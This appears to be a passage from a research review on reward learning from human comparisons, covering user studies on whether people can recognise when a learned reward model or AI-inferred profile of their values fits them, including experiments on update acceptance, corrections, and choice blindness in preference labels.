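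Suppose a robot has no information about how fast its owner wants it to move. If it asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, it can't predict the answer, but the owner can barely tell the speeds apart. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the owner's is nearly 1 bit, so the information gain, which is the difference between the two, is close to zero. If the choice is between 2 and 8 meters per second, the robot still can't predict the answer, but the owner is sure, so the gain is close to 1 bit.

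Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, one with a car and one with a robot that tossed an object into baskets. Another twelve tried them with a real robot arm. Each person answered fifteen questions from each method, in random order. On average, participants found the information-gain questions easier. At the end of each simulation, participants watched one trajectory optimized for each of their two learned rewards and said which better matched their preferences. They significantly favored the one from information gain. The twelve people who used the real arm did not make this comparison, because computing the optimized trajectories would have taken too long.

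Preferring one learned reward to another doesn't show that either one fits. Suppose the coffee robot's owner compares the misfit model, which ignores the laptop, with a worse one that also ignores spilling. The misfit model sends the robot over the laptop at speed 6 without a spill. The worse one sends it over the laptop at speed 8, spilling 3 milliliters. These trips score −4 and −8 under the owner's real weights, so the owner should prefer the misfit model and might do so in every test. But a trip around the laptop at speed 4 would have scored 4, and neither model produces it. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) points out that a choice also doesn't show how much better one option is.

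Bıyık and colleagues also had participants rank the features, described in plain language, before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers. This probably made the answers easier to learn from, but participants may then have compared the final behavior with the ranking they had just written. A ready-made list also makes people less likely to think of features that aren't on it. For example, the coffee robot's owner would have even less reason to think about laptops after ranking speed and spilling.

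### Rating behavior from learned, altered and random rewards

People who rate each behavior separately can give every option a low score. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) reports a user study that used separate ratings to evaluate three learned rewards per person. One was a weighted sum of features. The other two were more flexible functions, one fitted to answers to carefully chosen questions and the other to answers to random questions.

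| Learned reward | Accuracy on the user's test choices | User's average rating of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Flexible, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The weighted sum predicted choices as well as the flexible reward fitted to random questions, but the behavior it produced got the lowest average rating. A weighted sum can only reward more of a feature or less of it, so it favors extremes. It sometimes got high ratings when a user's preferred target was near the edge, but it generally failed to produce the desired behavior. The study reports significant differences only between the top row and each of the others, so the gap between 5.1 and 3.4 is less certain. Still, the ratings suggest that people can notice a bad fit that prediction accuracy doesn't reveal.

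A stronger design also includes rewards that the experimenter has deliberately made wrong. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes such a test with ten people and a simulated car. The program learned two rewards for each person, to allow for preferences that change with mood, for example when a driver is stuck behind a slow car. Participants then watched the car drive optimally for each of five rewards: their two learned rewards, an altered version of each, and a random reward. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would like to ride in the car.

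The two learned rewards got the highest ratings, and the difference was statistically significant. Most participants gave low ratings to the altered versions and the lowest to the random reward, though the pattern did not hold for everyone. There was no clear sign that mood affected which learned reward people preferred. Each person's two learned rewards were nearly the same anyway, with average scores that differed by 6% to 12%.

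This is better evidence of fit than a choice between two learned rewards, because people could have disliked all five drives. But the alterations to the rewards were large. Bıyık changed the weights at random, with a standard deviation of half the length of the weight vector. If all five weights vary independently by that much, the total change is typically slightly larger than the original vector. Bıyık limited how much the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions could change, so that the cars would still drive legally.

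The ratings also can't show whether people recognized their own preferences or just good driving, because nobody rated a drive based on another participant's reward. The learned rewards were similar across people, since nearly everyone wanted a fast car that avoided collisions. The program also started from a general driving reward, fitted to fifty earlier questions, and then adjusted it to each person. A participant might therefore have rated another participant's car just as highly.

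A task from another experiment in the thesis might make a better recognition test. Ten people taught a robot to toss an object into one of two baskets. Some preferred the near basket and others the far one, and some who wanted the far basket would rather see the robot overshoot than hit the near one. Because these preferences differ so much, another person's reward would be a useful comparison. Even in driving, a few people had unusual preferences, including one who preferred hitting another car to leaving the road.

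### Questions that show what a robot has learned

People also see a robot's behavior while teaching it, since every pairwise question asks them to compare two trajectories. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) argue that people use these questions to judge what the robot has learned, and that efficient questions can mislead them.

In their example, a robot has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. The question with the most information gain might compare a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but a person watching would think it hadn't learned to stack.

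Habibian and colleagues therefore model how a person interprets a question. For every feature, they calculate the average and the spread across the trajectories in the question. They compare these numbers with the average and spread across the behaviors the robot currently considers best. The closer the match, the more likely the person is to draw the right conclusion:

likelihood of the question ∝ exp(−squared distance between the two sets of numbers)

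Suppose the robot's best behaviors all have a stacking error of 0, and their heights average 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If a question shows two trajectories with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and stacking errors of 0, its averages and spreads match those of the best behaviors, so the exponential is 1. If one trajectory has a stacking error of 1 instead, the average error and its spread are both 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the exponential falls to 0.61. The robot picks questions based on the sum of their information gain and a measure of how well the person should understand what the robot has learned.

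In an online survey, fifty people watched questions chosen only to reveal the robot's knowledge, and correctly inferred which features it was unsure about. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, with both the combined method and information gain alone. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing, and rated the final behavior about the same with either method, so the more revealing questions did not noticeably slow the robot's learning.

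Another ten people took part in a follow-up with two tasks. In one, a sorting task, Habibian and colleagues prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, regardless of the participant's answers. After twelve of the combined questions, participants recognized that the robot had learned which shelf to use and how far back to place the cup, but not which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen only for information gain, the same people were undecided about whether the robot had learned each of the three.

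In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching and let the robot work by itself whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions, but participants erred by waiting too long rather than by accepting it too early. With the combined method, they let it start after about six questions. With pure information gain, they answered all twelve and never let it start.

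These results concern features that the robot had learned or was still unsure about. Habibian and colleagues did not test a robot that was confident and wrong. The coffee robot's fitted laptop weight is exactly 0, and if its program treated that weight as certain, it would have no reason to ask about the laptop. Even if a question included a laptop, both trajectories might pass over it. The owner would then have to notice a danger that both options shared while deciding which was better.

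### Accepting or rejecting an updated agent

Solomon and colleagues tested whether people notice when their own feedback has made an agent worse. They assigned participants a reward, a scoring rule for colored balls and lava. They recruited 308 people online and analyzed data from 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. Participants completed a tutorial, took a quiz on the rules and played three practice games.

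In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent play a board and marked a better action wherever they disagreed with the agent's. A program had six agents, trained in advance with different weights for the balls and the lava. From those close to the current agent, it picked the one whose actions most often matched all the corrections so far. The new agent might therefore also behave differently in situations the participant had never corrected.

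The experimenters told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. What participants saw next depended on their group.

| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed, with no chance to reject it |
| Same board | 62 | Old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Old and new agents on a board drawn at random from eighteen |
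| Contrast board | 73 | Old and new agents on the board where their scores differed most |

In the control group, where every update took effect, the new agent was better on the corrected board 74% of the time and better on average across the eighteen boards 65% of the time. Accepting every update would be right about two-thirds of the time, but would let through all the harmful ones.

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct overall if the participant picked the agent with the better average across the eighteen boards. They also scored choices by the corrected board alone. Their main comparison was between the same-board and contrast-board groups.

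| Update | Choice scored on | Same board | Contrast board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Eighteen boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Helpful | Corrected board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |

On harmful updates, which here include any that failed to improve the agent, the same-board group did worse than chance. The contrast-board group did better on these, and was also slightly more accurate than the same-board group on updates that helped across the eighteen boards. Greater suspicion of all updates therefore doesn't explain the improvement, because it would have led the contrast-board group to reject more of the helpful ones too.

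The order reverses in the bottom row because that row covers judgments about a single board, and people who watched the agents on that board could see which one played it better. Some of the contrast group's errors there may have been good decisions overall, since an update can improve play on one board and worsen it on others. The two groups did not differ reliably on updates that made the agent worse on the corrected board.

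The difference on harmful updates is large, but the evidence for it is a little weaker than the p-value of 0.0002 suggests, because the test treated each choice as independent even though the same person could make several.

Better choices also led to better agents. On average, the final agents scored 9.77 in the contrast group, 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a last game, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrast group, but not in the others, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. The contrast group also let the agent play most often, but the difference was clearly significant only against the random group.

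Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw demonstrations. But on one item, the same-board group agreed significantly more than the others that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. They were right, because they had watched their corrections take effect on the board they had corrected, but they learned little from this about the other boards.

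### Why the contrast board worked

Watching the same board can mislead people. As an invented example using the study's scoring rule, suppose a participant's corrections lead to a new agent that heads straight for the blue ball, which is worth 4 points. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 3 for each lava tile.

| | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected board, no lava in the way | 26 steps: 1.4 | 20 steps: 2.0 | +0.6 |
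| Board with lava in the way | 24 steps: 1.6 | 18 steps and two lava tiles: −3.8 | −5.4 |

If fifteen of the eighteen boards resemble the top row and three resemble the bottom row, the new agent loses 0.4 points per board on average. Someone who watches only the corrected board sees a real improvement and accepts the update. With a random board, they have a one-in-six chance of seeing the agent walk into the lava. The contrast board is certain to have lava in the way, because the scores differ most on those boards.

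Showing only the board with the largest difference can also mislead participants. If an update gained 6 points on one board and lost half a point on each of the other seventeen, it would lose 2.5 points in total, but participants would see only the gain. Contrast demonstrations work best when most of the harm occurs in a few situations. Solomon and colleagues say that their way of selecting boards may not work in other environments, and suggest combining it with demonstrations on the corrected board.

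The larger obstacle for safety is that Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to select the most revealing board. They had it because they wrote the scoring rule. A developer with only a learned reward can't do the same, and selecting boards with the learned reward instead can hide the error that people need to see.

Suppose an update changes the coffee robot in two ways. In an empty hallway, it moves at speed 7 instead of 3. At the table, it goes over the laptop at speed 6 instead of around it at speed 4. Under the owner's real weights, the scores of the old and new behavior differ by 4 in the hallway and by 8 at the table, so the owner should see the table. But the learned reward has a weight of 0 for the laptop, so under it the scores at the table differ by only 2. A program that picked the situation with the largest difference in learned reward would show the owner the hallway, where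 the new robot really is better.

### Choosing situations without the true reward

One substitute is to look for situations in which two agents behave differently, regardless of their scores. Solomon and colleagues credit this idea to Amitai and Amir, who selected demonstrations that maximize the disagreement between two agents. The method requires no reward function, and it could find the laptop in the example above, because the old robot goes around it and the new one goes over it. But many disagreements don't matter, such as passing an empty chair on the left or on the right, and the method can't identify the ones that do without information about what the owner wants. It would also miss the laptop if both agents carried coffee over it.

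A developer can also compare reward models instead of agents. Mindermann and colleagues propose asking the user to choose between candidate reward functions, and selecting each question to reveal as much as possible about the true reward function. This suits a designer who would otherwise keep adjusting a single reward until the resulting behavior looked right, because the questions focus on what is still uncertain.

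For the coffee robot, a developer might fit several reward models to the same forty comparisons. The comparisons don't constrain the laptop weight, so one model might give it −5 and another +3. With the laptop on the table, the route over it at speed 6 scores 1 under the first model and 9 under the second, while the route around it scores 4 under both. The models rank the routes differently, which is a reason to show the owner this situation. This difference disappears if the developer fits all the models with the same penalty for large weights, because each then gives the laptop a weight of 0 and ranks the wrong route first.

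The choice of situations also limits what these methods can find. Solomon and colleagues put together eighteen boards with varied layouts for the program to pick from. If a developer searches only recordings from days when the laptop was in another room, no measure of disagreement will find the problem, so someone has to think of including a situation with a laptop on the table.

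## Experiments in which people judge a model fit to their own choices

A developer can show people the fitted model itself, as a list of what they supposedly care about, instead of showing them a robot's behavior. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this most directly. They fitted a model to each participant's choices, described its weights in words and let participants correct the description. Then they measured how well the corrected model predicted choices and, separately, how much participants approved of it. They used the Bradley–Terry formula but did not train a system with the result.

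### How the weights get their names

In SARM and in Movva and colleagues' analysis of human feedback, a program first found the features, and a language model then interpreted each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues reversed this order. They took 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, and had a language model list five reasons why someone might choose each option over the other. The language model merged these reasons into recurring themes, then condensed the themes into ten dimensions. For movies, the dimensions included humor, emotional depth, action and historical authenticity. For moral dilemmas, they included moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and adherence to tradition.

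The next step was to measure each dimension. For humor, the language model judged which movie in each pair was more humorous, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned these judgments into a score for every movie. A regression then used the 4,096 numbers that represent a movie's description to predict its score, so the program can estimate the humor of any movie with a description. The program now represents a person's tastes with ten weights instead of 4,096.

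Suppose one movie scores 0.6 higher than another on humor, but 0.4 lower on action and 0.2 lower on historical authenticity. For a person with weights of 2 for humor, 1 for action and 3 for history, the weighted gap is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 in favor of the first movie, so the model gives a 55% probability that they pick it. If the person corrects the sentence about history to say that they don't care about it, that weight drops to 0, which raises the gap to 0.8 and the probability to 69%.

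For both movies and dilemmas, the ten dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation among the options. Even so, models limited to these dimensions predicted held-out choices at least about as well as models limited to the ten directions in which the options varied most. Each movie's description included its director and leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions concerned either, so someone who picks movies for the cast had no sentence about that to correct. For chatbot answers, fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance, captured only 6% of the variation, and the researchers did not test those dimensions with people.

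### Correcting the model in words

After each choice, some participants saw three sentences about themselves, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The sentences covered the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, relative to the largest possible difference on each. If the chosen movie was much funnier than the rejected one, the sentence was "You love humor intensity". The other wordings were "like", "are indifferent to", "aren't into" and "prefer to skip". For dilemmas, the wordings ranged from "downplay" to "prioritize". Each sentence was a guess based on a single choice, so many were bound to be wrong.

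One group could only keep or remove each sentence, while another could change its level. Suppose the five levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (the real values varied by dimension). Over the session, a participant sees four sentences about historical authenticity with levels of −2, −2, −1 and 1, which average −1. Removing the first two sentences makes them count as 0 and raises the average to 0. Changing both to "love" (2) instead raises the average to 1.

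The program then looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

total = −Σ log P + (λ/2) × Σ w² + (μ/2) × Σ (w − e)²

The first term is the usual measure of fit to the choices, and the second is the small penalty for large weights. In the third, w is the weight of a dimension and e is the average from the participant's corrections, rescaled to be comparable with the weights. This term grows as the weights move away from what the participant said, and μ sets how strongly it counts. If μ is 0, the corrections have no effect.

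This procedure could not have repaired the coffee robot's model. While the laptop was in another room, the two routes in each pair never differed on it, so the program would never have shown the owner a sentence about laptops in any of the twenty or forty chances to correct the model. A dimension that participants never see also gets an e of 0, and the third term pulls that dimension's weight toward 0.

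### Two experiments, on dilemmas and movies

Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people online for moral dilemmas and 449 for movies. Participants answered either "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" or "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" They did five practice rounds to learn the dimensions and then made twenty choices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and fitted two models to each person's choices.

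| Group | After each choice | Main model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | No sentences | Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions |
| Keep or remove | Kept or removed three sentences | Choices and corrections | Choices alone |
| Change level | Could change the level in three sentences | Choices and corrections | Choices alone |

At the end, participants compared the two models' profiles without knowing which was which, and marked on a six-point scale which felt more accurate. Each profile was a bar chart of the five dimensions with the most positive weights and the five with the most negative. There were only ten dimensions, so every profile showed all of them. For people who had made corrections, the two profiles therefore differed only in the order of the dimensions and the length of the bars.

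Participants also rated one prediction from each model. The program looked for pairs of options that the person had not seen, where the two models predicted opposite choices and one of them was confident. It highlighted the option a model predicted, and the participant rated that prediction's accuracy from 1 to 6. Such pairs are useful for comparing the models, because both would predict the same choice on most pairs. But each person rated only two predictions, and people may agree with a highlighted option more readily than they would choose it themselves.

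The researchers measured the model's accuracy without asking participants to judge it. They left out each of a person's twenty choices in turn, fitted the model to the other nineteen, and checked whether it predicted the missing one. Each choice therefore counts for 5 percentage points of that person's accuracy score.

### Where accuracy and endorsement part

Participants judged models that ran live in their web browsers with settings fixed in advance. For their main accuracy analysis, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose better settings afterward and tested them on people whose data had not influenced the choice. The table gives the accuracy gain over the rival model under both sets of settings. In the last two columns, positive numbers mean participants favored the main model.

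| Experiment and group | Accuracy gain, best settings | Accuracy gain, settings participants saw | Preference for profile | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | +8.1 points | +7.3 points | not analyzed | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Movies, choices only | +6.8 | +4.6 | not analyzed | +2.17 |
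| Movies, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Movies, change level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the choices-only groups, named dimensions predicted one or two more of the twenty choices than random directions did, and participants also rated the named dimensions' predictions much higher. This is evidence that people can tell a better model of themselves from a worse one by their predictions, at least when the worse one is very poor.

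Among people who made corrections, endorsement is a much weaker guide to accuracy. All four groups significantly preferred the corrected profile and the corrected model's predictions, but in three of them the corrected model they saw was not significantly more accurate than the one it was compared with. The group in the last row liked the corrected profile most, although its model's accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, or one extra correct prediction for every ten people.

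Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that corrections brought no gain in the keep-or-remove group for movies, even with the best settings. The effect size they report implies a 95% interval of very roughly −2 to +1 points, which probably rules out a large improvement. For the other groups, better settings recovered a gain. The researchers conclude that the live settings had pulled the weights too far toward the corrections. Participants preferred profiles that relied more on their own words than was best for predicting their choices.

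A bar chart can feel accurate simply because it repeats what someone said a few minutes ago. A participant who has just changed "aren't into" to "love" for a quality will naturally prefer a profile with a long bar for it. Reilly and Doherty's students likewise tended to find their stated rules more easily than their recovered ones.

The corrections might have improved the model in ways that held-out choices could not reveal, but this more charitable explanation can account for little of what happened here. It would apply if the coffee robot's owner could add "keep away from laptops" to the model and none of the held-out choices involved a laptop. The model would become much better without predicting any more of those choices correctly, so the owner would be right to endorse it and accuracy would be a poor test. Participants here, however, corrected only the qualities on which the two options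 differed most, and the other choices usually involved those qualities too.

Corrections helped most after the first few choices and helped less as choices accumulated. Even after twenty choices, such models are rough. In simulations with artificial participants who cared about two or three of the ten dimensions, models fitted to choices alone correctly predicted 56% to 63% of held-out choices in the two groups with corrections, and adding corrections raised this to 62% to 64%. The artificial participants chose somewhat inconsistently, so no model could have reached 100%. If a real person approves a profile of similar quality, that profile mispredicts more than a third of their choices.

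### Food donations: a fitted model against one's own rules

People can also write a model of their own preferences and compare it with the one fitted to their choices. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that redistributes surplus food. Employees chose who received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. The difficult question was how far volunteers should have to drive to reach people in greater need.

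Twenty-three people started the study: staff of the nonprofit, donors, volunteers and employees of organizations that received food. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, held over a year. In the first session, each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed on eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. A program fitted one weight per factor to the answers, using a formula that is closely related to Bradley–Terry but assumes bell-curve noise.

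In the second session, participants who wanted to elaborate wrote their own model by assigning scores to the factors, and they could add exceptions. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model. Finally, participants looked at both models and some of their decisions and chose the model that represented their beliefs more accurately.

Lee and colleagues designed this back-and-forth deliberately. They hoped that answering questions would expose people to situations they had not considered, that writing rules would make them spell out what they had been doing, and that new questions would show whether the rules held up. A model built this way partly records what people wanted and is partly a product of the exercise. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, but that the method of building a model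 may have influenced which beliefs it captured. If it did, a participant could sincerely endorse two models that would send the same food to different places.

Unlike the coffee robot's forty comparisons, these questions tested every weight, because the program drew the recipients at random across the full range of every factor, excluding only improbable combinations of income and poverty. However, Lee and colleagues left out the type of organization and its address, because these might suggest the clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers. As a result, someone who believed that shelters should come before food pantries could not express this in either model.

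For each donation, every person's approved model ranked the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third, and the recipient with the most points is recommended first. In tests on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without longer trips. This result supports the group's policy, but it doesn't show that each model fit its owner, because the other rankings can outweigh one from a faulty model.

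### Values inferred from a month of chats

In the remaining studies, a language model wrote a profile of each person from what they had written or watched. Unlike a reward model, such a profile has no weights fitted to choices and does not score outputs, but people judge it much as they would judge a summary of a reward model.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They sent an average of 159 messages about work, friends, hobbies and other topics. They also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rating 57 short statements about what matters to a person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The ratings give scores for 19 values, such as achievement, tradition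 and care for nature. A language model then rated the same 57 statements on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

The language model's answer matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both sets of answers were independent and spread evenly over the six points, the figures would be 17% and 44%. Real answers bunch together, so a model can come close to most people's answers on a value without distinguishing one person from another. On the importance of forming one's own ideas, 74.6% of answers were within one point, but the agreement score was 0.01, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For humility, only 58.7% of answers were within one point, yet the agreement score was 0.48, the highest of all 19 values.

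Yun and colleagues also turned each set of answers into a chart and asked participants, who did not know the source of either, which represented their values better. Fifteen chose the chart from the questionnaire and five chose the one from the chats. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the questionnaire chart came from participants' own answers, so they were partly recognizing what they had said about themselves.

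Those who preferred the chart from the chats had some good reasons. One had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of a scale, and that the language model had been more opinionated. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard for judging whether people chose correctly, as the regression weights were in the psychology experiments.

### When silence counts as indifference

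One error in this study closely resembles the coffee robot's zero weight for the laptop. A doctoral student had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about the importance of a secure and stable country. The subject had never come up in the chats, and the language model treated its absence as a sign of indifference, giving the statement a 2 with the explanation that it was "not really something I think about".

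The student then read the explanation and agreed with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The questionnaire may have recorded a value he only thought he should hold. Yun and colleagues see a risk that a fluent explanation led him to disown a value he does hold. Either way, when asked to inspect the profile, he did not object to the number, even though he remembered having answered differently. In the coffee example, by contrast, the danger was that an owner might overlook the zero.

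Other participants did object. One had rated the importance of wealth at 5, but the language model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He called the connection "super forced". Another gave caring for nature the highest rating, and was surprised that the model gave it a 2 even though he had talked about meditation. The model was sometimes right about topics that participants had not discussed directly. A third participant had never discussed national security as such, but the model matched his rating of 5 by drawing on his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

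The same participants also rated answers that four versions of a language model gave in their place. They scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was "like me", without knowing how the researchers had produced it. Three of the five questions were ones the participant would use to get to know a potential friend. On those three, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, answers based on the questionnaire 4.62, answers based on random values 3.70, and answers meant to represent the opposite of the participant 2.27.

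On average, people could tell their own profile from an invented one, but they rated the invented one higher than they should have. Some participants gave its random answers middling scores because the answers were pleasant and general. One rated both his own version and its opposite 6 out of 6 on a question, explaining that the two didn't contradict each other. The ratings also reflected style as well as values, even though an answer can sound like someone and still take a position they would reject. The version based on chats could imitate a person's phrasing, and one participant recognized her exact words.

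### Labels and inferences in products

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, surveyed thousands of US users of a commercial video platform, the largest sample among these experiments. A clustering program grouped each person's recently watched videos by topic, and a language model wrote a label for the interest behind each group. Users saw three videos from one group and, if they remembered watching them, rated the label. Over 80% said the label summarized the videos very or extremely closely.

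That question is about the videos, so a stranger who had seen the same three could have answered it. A second question, which came closer to measuring preferences, asked users how interested they were in seeing more videos on the topic, and 71% expressed strong interest. So at least 9% of respondents found the label accurate but weren't strongly interested in seeing more videos on the topic. People watch many things once or out of boredom, and a system that treats everything they watched as something they want more of will sometimes be wrong. Users mainly complained about labels that missed important interests, relied on sporadic viewing, were out of date or repeated one another.

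Wang and colleagues also compared the new profiles with topics from an older method. Of the users surveyed, 57% preferred the new profiles and 20% rated the two equally. When the platform used such interests to help select videos over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, a small but statistically significant change. The live system used a smaller language model, chosen for its low cost, and grouped videos by how they looked and sounded. The profiles in the survey came from videos grouped by meaning, which had produced better labels in earlier tests. The survey's 80% therefore does not apply directly to the labels used for live recommendations.

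Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked people more directly about themselves. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their conversation histories to a tool that inferred things they had not stated, such as personality traits, relationships and goals. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it scored as especially sensitive. Participants rated 77.2% of these 215 inferences as accurate. Because the selection favored inferences that stood out or were sensitive, this percentage doesn't estimate the tool's overall accuracy.

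Here too, participants did not always approve of inferences they rated as accurate. They found 7% of all inferences accurate but uncomfortable, and they considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One person accepted a description of how she planned things but couldn't see why ChatGPT would need it. Participants found a further 10.2% of all inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One objected that the tool had turned a single request into a habit, and wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong.

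Approval also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort with the same inferences was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company itself would use them, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that take actions for the user. Monteiro and colleagues thus show why "Is this true of you?" and "Should a system act on this?" should be asked separately. A user might judge a reward model accurate and still have good reason not to let a system act on it.

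### Nobody saw a stranger's profile

In all these studies, people judged material about themselves. Any alternative came from their own data, an invented set of values or a deliberate reversal.

| Study | Material about the person | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, choices only | Weights on named dimensions | Weights on random directions, from the same choices |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, corrections | Weights from choices and corrections | Weights from the same choices alone |
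| Lee and colleagues | Weights from choices | Rules the person wrote |
| Yun and colleagues, charts | Values inferred from chats | The person's questionnaire answers, or an opposite chart |
| Yun and colleagues, written answers | Answers based on chats or the questionnaire | Answers based on random or opposite values |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest labels | Topics from an older method |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Inferences from chats | None |

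Reilly and Doherty's students, by contrast, had to find their own rule among other students' rules. Without other people's rules or profiles for comparison, an experimenter can't tell whether people recognize themselves or just approve of a description that would suit most people. If nearly everyone in the movie experiment liked emotional depth and disliked stressful survival stories, nearly everyone would approve of a profile with those two bars at the top and bottom. People sometimes believe profiles that a researcher made up. Controls with random or opposite values partly address this problem, but random values may not resemble any real person's, and opposite values are usually easy to reject.

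A participant comparing their two profiles has to favor one even if they find both wrong, as in the comparisons between two learned driving rewards. The separate ratings of predictions avoid this problem, but they cover only one pair of options per model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted hundreds of profiles on the same ten dimensions, so they could have run a stricter test by showing each participant a stranger's chart along with their own and asking, for each one, whether it described them. Suppose 80% accepted their own profile and 75% accepted the stranger's. The charts would then mostly describe tastes that people share, and approval would be little evidence that a profile fit the individual. If only 20% accepted the stranger's, the same 80% would be good evidence that people had recognized something of their own. The researchers could make the test harder by picking a stranger whose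 profile differs in only one or two important bars, since users are most likely to mistakenly approve a reward model that is nearly right.

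## Why people approve models that do not fit them

Earlier experiments suggested that people may approve a model that doesn't fit them because they assume an update is an improvement, or because they don't know their own weights well enough to spot a wrong one. Researchers have also studied less obvious causes. People may not notice that a choice attributed to them isn't theirs, or they may accept a description because it is flattering or vague. Their choices may also shift toward the model, or training may have made the system better at winning approval.

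### Choices people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

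People objected at once in only 46 of the 354 swapped rounds (13%). Counting suspicions they mentioned afterward, they caught at most 26% of the swaps. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones, and some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. How often it occurs depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones.

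In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on the kind of choices that reward models learn from. Fifty online workers each compared twenty pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one answer by itself on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. Four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

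Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about how bright the planet is.

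Most of the explanations were less clearly invented than that one. Wu sorted them by which answer they described.

| Content of the explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

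The second row suggests that many participants who didn't object still remembered something about their real choice. In a questionnaire afterward, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation. Together with the eleven who had objected at least once, they make up 40% of participants. Language models did the initial sorting of the explanations, and Wu notes that more human checking would strengthen the results.

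### Noticing without objecting

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often notice that their choice has been swapped but keep quiet about it. They may think they pressed the wrong key, or hesitate to accuse the experimenter. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between photographs on a screen while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after both reported and unreported swaps. Participants often failed to report swaps they had detected, and they missed more swaps when the two options were hard to tell apart.

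The evidence is weaker for swaps that participants never reported, even when asked later. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable pupil data for such swaps. A wider pupil also shows only that the person registered something, not that they knew what was wrong.

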